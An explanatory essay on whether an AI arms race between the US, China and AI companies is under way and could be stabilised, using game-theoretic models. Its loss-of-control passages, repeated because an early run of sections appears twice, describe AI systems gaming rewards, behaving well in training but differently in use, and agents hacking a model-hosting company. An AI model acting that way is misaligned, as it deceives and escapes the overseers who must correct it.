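# Can an AI arms race be stabilised, and who could be trusted to win it?

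## What is an AI arms race, and is one under way?

An AI arms race is a competition in which rivals speed up the development of artificial intelligence mainly because they fear each other's progress. The rivals can be states, above all the United States and China, or companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. The competition includes weapons, but most of it concerns general-purpose systems that write software, do research and carry out long tasks with little supervision. American fears of losing such a race date from 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Since then, people have routinely cited the race as a reason to build AI faster and regulate it less. Scholars disagree about whether "arms race" is the right term and whether China is trying to win one.

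Much of the worry is about systems that, on most accounts, do not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all of them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that the gap between superintelligence and humans could be as wide as that between humans and fieldmice. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and note that estimated timelines have shortened quickly since.

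US government documents use "super intelligence" differently. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and left his science adviser to define the term later, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump mandates 'super intelligence' replace 'AI' in US government*. An American official who promises to lead the world in super intelligence is therefore promising to lead it in AI, a much smaller claim.

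A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Technological leads seldom grow that large, because competitors copy and catch up. AI might be an exception. Once AI systems do much of AI research, each generation helps to build the next, and a country that reaches that point a few months early could pull away faster than anyone can follow. Researchers call this feedback process an intelligence explosion. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production, which would hold back the resulting growth.

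The competition can start even if nobody wants domination. A government that trains a powerful model to defend its own networks also acquires a tool for breaking into other people's. Its neighbours cannot tell which use it intends, so they build models of their own, and everyone ends up spending more and feeling less safe. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe.

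Loss of control is a different kind of danger because the threat comes from the technology itself. An AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and nobody can correct it any more. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour that looks right, and a system can learn to collect the reward in ways they never wanted, or behave well in training and differently in use. Rendall and colleagues argue that current systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and they cite the investigations into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A system could do harm without malice. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared humanity to ants on land that engineers are about to flood for a hydroelectric scheme.

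### Three races under one name

The phrase "arms race" best fits the competition among armed forces to put AI into drones, targeting, cyber operations and command. The US Department of Defense raised its AI budget request from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on research into how American technology firms promoted the idea of a contest with China. Palantir and Scale AI, two firms that sell AI to the military, pressed for the increase by pointing to Chinese spending, and both won large contracts in the same years.

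States also compete over AI in general, but it is unclear what winning would mean. Officials under President Joe Biden worried that the first country to reach AGI would gain an irreversible lead. David Sacks, Trump's first AI czar, described victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". A race to AGI might have an end point, and the loser might never recover. Competition between states to sell chips and software abroad is ordinary commercial rivalry, which can continue indefinitely and in which a country that falls behind one year can recover the next. Much confusion comes from citing evidence of this rivalry as proof of a race to AGI.

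Finally, companies race one another for customers, investment and the prestige of having the best model. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI governance, and the researcher Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that the real race to AGI is among American companies, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification". If they are right, a treaty between Washington and Beijing would not by itself slow that race, since OpenAI would still be competing with Anthropic and Google. But the race between companies and the race between countries reinforce each other. Companies cite China when they ask for power stations and lighter regulation, and governments that fear China buy from the companies.

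Many scholars would reserve the term "arms race" for military competition. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found fair agreement that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, although it can include one in military applications. The main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile. A missile is valuable mainly because it changes the balance of power with an enemy, whereas an AI system that speeds up drug discovery is valuable even if no enemy exists. Its owner also loses nothing if a rival gets one too.

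Inspectors can count missiles, whereas tests of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong. Another difference is that private firms do most AI development. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, argued in *Time* in 2023 that a race to superintelligence, unlike an arms race, may have no human winner. Rendall and colleagues take up her objection. Some writers Hatz reviews prefer the term "technology race". One group of them, led by Stafford, models AI competition as a cross between a nuclear security dilemma and a patent race. Barnhart compares it with the space race, in which prestige mattered a great deal.

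These objections have force against anyone who thinks of AI as a weapon, but less against a definition of the race based on motive. Under that definition, two countries could be racing over a peaceful technology if each hurries because it fears what the other might do with a lead. But motives are hard to observe, and a country may build quickly because it wants growth or has an ageing population.

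### Two ways of being stable

A race is stable when no rival gains by suddenly speeding up, attacking or breaking an agreement. Cold War strategists distinguished arms race stability, in which neither side has a reason to build faster, from crisis stability, in which neither side has a reason to strike first during a confrontation.

Whether countries are in an arms race is a separate question from whether either has reason to attack first. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building nuclear weapons for decades, but each had good reason not to attack because enough of the other's submarines, hidden at sea, would survive to retaliate. Two countries could agree to freeze AI development and still be in great danger if a surprise attack on a few data centres would leave the victim helpless.

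In a crisis, a leader who prefers peace may still strike first if she thinks the enemy is likely enough to attack. Suppose she assigns the value P to peace, F to a war in which her side strikes first, and S to a war in which the enemy does, with P higher than F and F higher than S. If she believes that the enemy will strike with probability p, waiting is worth (1 − p)P + pS on average, and striking is worth F. She does better to strike when p is greater than (P − F)/(P − S). With illustrative values of 0 for peace, −20 for striking first and −100 for being struck first, the threshold is 20 per cent. If some new technology makes a disarming strike look more effective, so that F rises to −5, the threshold falls to 5 per cent. She still prefers peace to either war, but a much smaller risk of attack is now enough to make her strike, and the enemy knows this because it can do the same calculation.

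AI could make a first strike look more attractive and make each side more suspicious of the other.

### What a race could cost

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers: being overtaken by a rival, starting a war, and losing control of AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races.

Rendall and colleagues argue that the risk of being overtaken, which advocates of racing cite as a reason to go faster, is a reason for the United States not to race. At most one country can win, nothing guarantees that it will be the United States, and in their view China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. An American sprint could therefore provoke China into racing and winning. The argument depends on the premise about China. If China is already racing hard in secret, American restraint would not prevent a race and might cause the United States to lose it.

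An AI arms race could lead to war in several ways. Faster military AI leaves less time for decisions, and a weaker nuclear power that is losing ground may be tempted to let machines decide on a launch. The Soviet Union's "dead hand", a system for automating retaliation, is a precedent. Because nobody can count AI capability the way they count bombers, two governments may each conclude that they would win, especially if a secret cyberattack has crippled one of them without its knowledge. Some analysts also worry that advanced AI could cancel an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missiles, or by making a missile defence that lets nothing through.

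The political scientist James Fearon answers that countermeasures would defeat such schemes, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. He may well be right about the engineering. Rendall and colleagues reply that an unjustified fear of a first strike can still make leaders quick to strike. This seems to me the stronger point, because the threshold for striking in a crisis depends on what leaders believe.

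## What is an AI arms race, and is one under way?

An AI arms race is a competition in which rivals speed up the development of artificial intelligence mainly because they fear each other's progress. The rivals can be states, chiefly the United States and China, or companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. The contest includes weapons but mostly concerns general-purpose systems that write software, do research and carry out long tasks with little supervision. American fears of losing such a race date from 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Since then, people have commonly cited the race as a reason to build faster and regulate less. Scholars disagree about whether "arms race" is the right term and whether China is taking part in one.

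Much of the worry concerns systems that, on most accounts, do not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all of them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that the gap between superintelligence and humans could be as wide as the one between humans and fieldmice. They cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they note that estimates of the time remaining have shortened quickly since.

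US government documents use "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and left his science adviser to define the term later, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump mandates 'super intelligence' replace 'AI' in US government*. An American official who promises to lead the world in super intelligence is therefore promising to lead it in AI, which is a much smaller claim.

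A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Technological leads seldom go that far, because competitors copy and catch up. AI might be an exception. Once AI systems do much of AI research, each generation helps to build the next, so a country that reaches that point a few months early could keep widening its lead. Researchers call the rapid progress from this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production, which would slow the resulting growth.

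The competition can start even if nobody wants domination. A government that trains a powerful model to defend its own networks also acquires a tool for breaking into other people's. Other governments cannot see which use it intends, so they build their own models, and everyone ends up spending more and feeling less safe. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe.

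Loss of control is a different kind of danger because it comes from the technology rather than from a rival. An AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and nobody can correct it. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour that looks right, but a system can learn to collect the reward in ways they never wanted, or to behave well in training and differently in use. Rendall and colleagues argue that current systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and they cite the investigations into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A system does not need to be malicious to be dangerous, and the physicist Stephen Hawking compared humanity's position to that of ants on land that engineers are about to flood for a hydroelectric scheme.

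### Three races under one name

The term "arms race" best fits the competition among armed forces to put AI into drones, targeting, cyber operations and command. The US Department of Defense raised its AI budget request from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, cited competition with China when they pressed for more Pentagon spending, and both won large contracts in the same period.

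States also compete over AI in general, but it is unclear what winning would mean. Officials under President Joe Biden worried that whichever country reached AGI first would gain an irreversible lead. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar under Trump, described victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". A race to AGI might have a definite end, and the loser might never recover. Selling more chips and software than China is ordinary commercial rivalry between countries, and one that falls behind one year can catch up the next. Much confusion comes from citing evidence of the commercial rivalry as proof of a race to AGI.

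Companies also race one another for customers, investment and the prestige of having the best model. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI governance, and the researcher Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that American companies are running the race to AGI among themselves, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification". If they are right, a treaty between the US and China would not remove the pressure to race, because OpenAI would still be competing with Anthropic and Google. But the rivalries between companies and between countries reinforce each other. Companies invoke China when they ask for power stations and lighter regulation, and governments that fear China buy from the companies.

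*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, although it can include one in military applications. Their main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile. Unlike a missile, which is useful chiefly for its effect on the balance with an enemy, an AI system that speeds up drug discovery is useful even if no enemy exists, and its owner loses nothing when a rival gets one too.

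AI capability is also harder to measure than a missile arsenal, because inspectors can count missiles, while tests of AI are imprecise and often wrong. Another difference is that private firms do most AI development. Katja Grace, who studies forecasts of AI, argued in *Time* in 2023 that a race to superintelligence, unlike an arms race, may have no human winner, an objection that Rendall and colleagues take up. Some of the scholars Hatz reviews prefer the term "technology race". Stafford and colleagues model AI competition as a cross between a nuclear security dilemma and a race for a patent, while Barnhart compares it with the space race, in which prestige mattered a great deal.

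These objections are stronger against the view that AI is a weapon than against a definition of the race based on motive. Under that definition, two countries could be in a race over an entirely peaceful technology if each hurries because it fears what the other might do with a lead. But motives are hard to observe, and a country may build quickly for other reasons, such as wanting growth or having an ageing workforce.

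### Two ways of being stable

A race is stable when no rival gains by suddenly speeding up, attacking or breaking an agreement. Cold War strategists distinguished arms race stability, in which neither side has a reason to build faster, from crisis stability, in which neither side has a reason to strike first during a confrontation.

An arms race and a strong incentive to attack first can exist separately. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building nuclear weapons for decades, but each had a good reason not to attack because enough of the other's submarines, hidden at sea, would survive to retaliate. Two countries might agree to freeze AI development and still be in great danger if a surprise attack on a few data centres would leave the victim helpless.

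A leader who prefers peace may still strike first if she thinks an attack is likely enough. Suppose she assigns the value P to peace, F to a war in which her side strikes first, and S to a war in which the enemy does, with P higher than F and F higher than S. If she believes the enemy will strike with probability p, waiting is worth (1 − p)P + pS on average, and striking is worth F. She does better to strike when p is greater than (P − F)/(P − S). Take, for illustration, values of 0 for peace, −20 for striking first and −100 for being struck first. The threshold is then 20 per cent. If a new technology makes a disarming strike look more effective, so that F rises to −5, the threshold falls to 5 per cent. She still prefers peace, but a much smaller fear of attack is now enough to make her strike, and the enemy, who can do the same calculation, knows this.

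### What a race could cost

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in an AI arms race: being overtaken by a rival, triggering a war, and losing control of AI altogether. The first two were also dangers in earlier arms races, but the third is new.

Rendall and colleagues argue that the risk of being overtaken, which advocates of racing cite as a reason to speed up, is a reason not to race. At most one country can win, nothing guarantees that it will be the United States, and in their view China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. An American sprint could therefore prompt China to enter the race and win it. This argument depends on the premise about China. If China is already racing in secret, American restraint won't prevent the race and may cause the United States to lose it.

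An AI arms race could lead to war in several ways. Faster military AI leaves less time for decisions, and a weaker nuclear power that is losing ground may be tempted to let machines decide on a launch. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count bombers, so two governments may each conclude that they would win, and a cyberattack may already have crippled one of them without its knowledge. Some analysts also worry that advanced AI could make a country's nuclear deterrent useless, either by finding its submarines and mobile missiles or by creating a missile defence that lets nothing through.

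The political scientist James Fearon answers that states could thwart such schemes with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. He may well be right about the engineering. But as Rendall and colleagues reply, even an unjustified fear of a first strike can make states quick to attack, because leaders in a crisis act on what they believe.

A deliberate preventive war looks less likely. Leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the United States and China seem unlikely to attack a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like a civilian computing project. That might change if they saw clear signs that the rival's AI had begun to improve itself very quickly. American leaders accepted a risk of nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. The two countries could also come into conflict over Taiwan without either planning to, since it makes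 a large share of the world's advanced chips and Beijing disputes its status.

A race makes loss of control more likely because powerful AI can be built faster if it doesn't have to be safe. Competitors have less time for safety research, share less of it, and have reasons to loosen restraints. The least cautious developer may then determine the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose own strategy for superintelligence relies on deterrence, as warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

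Experts still disagree about how large the risk is. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023, thought it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The case against racing holds even without a high estimate of the risk, because it requires only that taking care takes time. The concern about war through misjudgement requires even fewer assumptions about the future, since commanders trusting AI too much would be enough to cause one.

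### Is a race between states under way?

Two states are in an AI arms race only if both are speeding up and fear of the other is a main reason. Public statements are the easiest evidence to collect but also the weakest, because politicians and executives tailor them to voters and investors. Actions that require sacrifice are stronger evidence, such as strict secrecy, very large state spending, and the concentration of computing power in government hands. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted that a race to AGI had begun. A year later, writing with Rendall, they still saw nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

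Some American calls for a race have been explicit. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. But the commission can only make recommendations, and this one is evidence of what the commissioners believed about China, not of what China was doing. Frederick Kempe, the president of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, agrees that America must win but rejects the comparison with the Manhattan Project. In *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence*, which the council published in November 2025, he points out that the Manhattan Project was a secret, centralised government programme, whereas private industry built modern AI.

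The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 carries more weight because it is government policy. Its title includes "Winning the Race", and its first line places the United States in a race for global dominance in AI. But its measures are fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres, more government purchasing and wide adoption of American technology abroad. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The plan is therefore good evidence that the administration wants to lead in AI, but not that it is trying to reach AGI before China does.

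Trump's statements became more insistent in the autumn of 2026, after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. On 14 September, he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that the United States must beat China and that fears of an AI takeover were a "hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. He also proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" At the United Nations on 22 September, he vowed to encourage the technology and not to rein it in (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026). Four days later, just after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, he refused to put "brakes" on AI and said he would "rather not integrate" American efforts with Chinese ones, because America was far ahead (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

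In October he set up a Super Intelligence Force to keep America in the lead. On 19 November, he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). He conceded, though, that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

The president's remarks over these three months are too consistent to be a slip. They show that he sees AI as a contest with a winner and will resist limits on it. They show less of the fear that is part of the definition of an arms race, because he sounds confident when he says that he is far ahead and that the danger is a hoax. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads the new task force, came closer to expressing that fear when he said that "the risk of not being first is high",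 a remark quoted in STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). The administration has also repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which is an odd choice for a government racing to stay ahead.

The Chinese evidence looks different. The government's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Its purpose is to spread AI through industry, support growth and cope with a shrinking workforce. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That wording is cautious, and it is ambiguous because the Chinese term for AGI can equally mean AI with many uses. Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, examined the 2017 plan that first alarmed Washington and found a target of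 one trillion yuan for the AI industry by 2030, only a little above what market forecasters expected anyway. He is right that this looks like ordinary industrial policy, but the plan predates ChatGPT and is little evidence of what Chinese leaders came to want afterwards.

Published plans cannot rule out a secret Chinese programme. The government's actions are better evidence, because data centres on the scale needed are harder to hide than a policy. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-style project. Transformer reports no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralise computing power, which a state-led drive for AGI on the American model would need.

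Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, set out a roadmap to artificial superintelligence in a speech in September 2025, and the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have also said they want to build AGI. Wu's roadmap is evidence that superintelligence is no longer a purely American aspiration. Whether it is also evidence of the Chinese state's aims depends on how much control one thinks the party has over companies. Kempe holds that Chinese firms put themselves at risk if they fail to serve the party. If so, a company as large as Alibaba would be unlikely to announce such a goal against Beijing's wishes. But Beijing may tolerate the goal without funding it, and Wu has a commercial reason to promote it because Alibaba sells cloud services.

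Transformer compares funding to show that Chinese firms lag. Zhipu raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. The comparison is a little unfair because Zhipu is a start-up, and China also has established companies such as Alibaba.

### Who built the story

Ó hÉigeartaigh has made the most sustained case that the race between states is largely an American invention. In his 2026 book chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction", quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he concludes that US-associated actors "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story that China is seeking superintelligence and lasting dominance. "When the Chips Are Down", an April 2026 paper he wrote with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, gives the history behind this argument, and the Transformer article retells much of it.

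In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook about a privacy scandal, he warned them that restrictions would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The *New Yorker* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that one official later concluded the claim was a sales pitch. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every request to China, including its request for looser copyright rules for training data.

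People also use the arms race story to support opposite policies. Anthropic's leaders cite the race when they ask for tighter controls on chip exports, and Nvidia's leaders cite it when they ask for looser ones. The argument is therefore probably shaped partly by the people who make it.

The story may still be true. People who profit from a warning are sometimes right, and Transformer grants that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns. Josh Chin and Raffaele Huang, reporting for the *Wall Street Journal* in November 2025, judged that fear was driving both countries as much as hope was. But Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors show that American claims about Chinese intentions have come largely from interested parties and need checking against Chinese sources.

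Chinese officials and advisers have also given the other side some evidence for its case by refusing to slow down. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's appeal, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, as Xinhua reported in *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-backed *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's development and wrote of a "silent AI Cold War". At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee for AI strategy, said, "Development is paramount." He also wanted regulators to make AI trustworthy without holding the technology back, according to Faisal's *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (2026).

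A racing state would make these refusals, but so would a government that wants AI for its factories and has never accepted that AGI is close, so they don't prove that China is racing. Guo was answering a question that mixed slower development with the danger of China gaining an advantage, so he may have been rejecting containment as much as caution. Indifference to risk doesn't explain the refusals either, because Mint reports that China's cyberspace regulator had just updated its safety framework with a warning that the technology might escape human control. Xi presented AI as a "symphony of international cooperation" in a July speech quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), but that is also a declaration and should be treated as sceptically as Trump's.

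The *Global Times* editorial may be the most telling evidence, because it expresses fear. It treats an American's plea for safety as a plot to keep China down, which is how a security dilemma begins. On the evidence to December 2026, the race between companies is real, the US government has declared a race of some kind, and nobody has shown that the Chinese state is racing to AGI. That last finding could change quickly, and American rhetoric could contribute. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told the group that the plan's first line had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

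## When would a state gain by stopping?

A government can think that racing to superintelligence endangers everyone and still race, because what it would gain by stopping depends on what its rival does. Game theory, the mathematics of such choices, describes this problem in two ways. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whether or not the other races. In a trust dilemma, each side races only because it fears that the other will. Much of the dispute over whether a moratorium (an agreed halt to developing AI beyond a stated level) could hold is about which of these games the United States and China are playing.

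### Two dilemmas

Two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they betray each other.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, gives a version with nuclear weapons. Building the bomb costs a country 1. If only one country builds it, that country can take 2 from its rival. If both build it, each loses 1 and the result is a stand-off. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the country choosing the row.

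| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| Build | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Building is better by 1 in either column, so both countries build and end up with −1, although both could have had 0.

In a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, each country prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use these numbers for a race to superintelligence:

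| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| Race | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(They print the 0 and the 2 the other way round. In the usual reading order, that would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did, which isn't the game they describe.) Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, so neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Restraint has the higher average payoff when q is above 1/9.

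The two games call for different policies. In a prisoner's dilemma, an American president who knew for certain that China had stopped would still have a reason to speed up, so a treaty would need penalties or rewards large enough to outweigh the benefit of winning the race. In a trust dilemma, neither side wants to cheat, but each needs to be convinced that the other has really stopped, so a treaty could rely mainly on inspection.

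### Trading safety for speed

The first formal model of an AI race, in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), gives teams no option to stop. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 1 therefore considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

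Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), where e is enmity and n is the number of teams, or zero if that figure is negative. More teams mean more risk because the danger a team creates by cutting corners matters only if it wins, and with many rivals it probably won't. Setting μ at 2 and enmity at 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

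| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race is more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak takes risks to go faster and make up the difference, and a leader that sees a rival close behind gives up safety to stay ahead. Halving the enmity between two teams cuts the risk from 33% to 19% when each knows only its own capability, and from 42% to 23% when each also knows the other's.

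There are exceptions. When enmity is low and shortcuts strongly affect who wins, the race can be safer if every team knows all the teams' capabilities than if each knows only its own. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than shortcuts, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams take shortcuts and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

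The team with the best score always wins that contest. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely, and find that decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small shortcut is worth more. They also revise the result about information. Two states that can see each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or find that they are close and cut corners. In the paper's plotted example, openness is safer when decisiveness is below 6 and secrecy is safer when it is above 6, on a scale where 0 means that capability makes no difference.

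They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the Americans would think they were hopelessly behind and give up. But he hadn't shown them the missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed it was behind, so it had every reason to hurry. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the Americans had more than a thousand.

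The atomic bomb illustrates the role of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published important results on fission. Once the estimates narrowed and success looked achievable, the Americans turned to secrecy and enormous spending. A few historical cases chosen to fit a model can't confirm it, and building too many missiles differs from building an unsafe one. Still, the missile case suggests that a country should be wary of exaggerating its progress in AI to discourage a rival.

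### Weighing the prize against the danger

The RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a simpler choice, in which two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development. One of them is sure to build AGI first, and it gets A while the other gets B. If both choose the same speed, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the careful country comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

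A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average, before subtracting the danger, c. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is a quarter. Mutual care is then worth 6 to each country, and accelerating alone adds 2. If c is 1, a lone accelerator gets 7, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, it gets 5 and would have done better to hold back, so the game is a trust dilemma. Which game the countries are in depends on whether the danger exceeds the gain, and it can do so even when catastrophe is far from certain.

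In this model, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should do the same, however large c is, because it will suffer that damage either way. This result follows from the assumption that one reckless country does as much damage as two, which Abraham and colleagues admit may be wrong.

In the next version of the model, the countries choose repeatedly. In ordinary repeated games, players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who cheats. But AGI ends the game when it arrives, and nobody can punish the winner afterwards. Suppose that both countries have to fix their speed in advance, and that c is still 1. If AGI has an even chance of arriving in any round, restraint holds only if careful development brings in at least 1 more per round than racing alone would. If the chance is one in ten, 1/9 more is enough. So restraint becomes harder as AGI appears closer. I expect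 acceleration to earn more in the meantime, because faster developers have better products to sell. If so, repetition would make a prisoner's dilemma worse.

The requirement is easier to meet if the countries can react to each other and both accelerate permanently once either does. When AGI is distant, each country only has to do better per round under mutual care than under mutual racing.

Abraham and colleagues also note that the payoffs may differ between countries. If China mainly wants to spread AI through its economy, as its published plans suggest, it would lose less by coming second and so have less reason to race than a symmetrical model implies.

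*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, is more pessimistic. Mutual cooperation would bring the United States and China the most growth, but in Root's basic game they end up sabotaging each other. Adding superweapons, repeated play or the possibility of a first strike makes matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds existential risks that accumulate over time. In two quite different RAND models, then, cooperation depends on how dangerous AI is compared with what a country could win.

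Katzke and Futerman think that racing must be more dangerous if the usual case for it is right. People who want the United States to race generally assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this. If so, China and Russia would have reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the survival of the country that built it if that country lost control of it. Control would be hardest during a sudden jump in capability, which is also what would stop rivals from catching up. Katzke and Futerman add that the few people in charge of such a system could end democracy at home. Given these risks, each state should prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would race only if it expected others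 to.

A state thinking only of its survival might still race. If American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't, racing looks safer to them. For stopping to look safer, an agreement would have to bring that 20% below 10%, which would require some way of checking compliance, though not a perfect one.

This argument is a good answer to people who believe in a decisive military advantage, but it is weaker as a description of actual governments, because Katzke and Futerman assume that states want security rather than supremacy. A government that wanted to dominate might value racing alone at 12 instead of 2 in the second table above, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

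### A model of a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out how bad loss of control would have to be before a moratorium served a state's own interests. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe. But anyone can check the mathematics, which is public.

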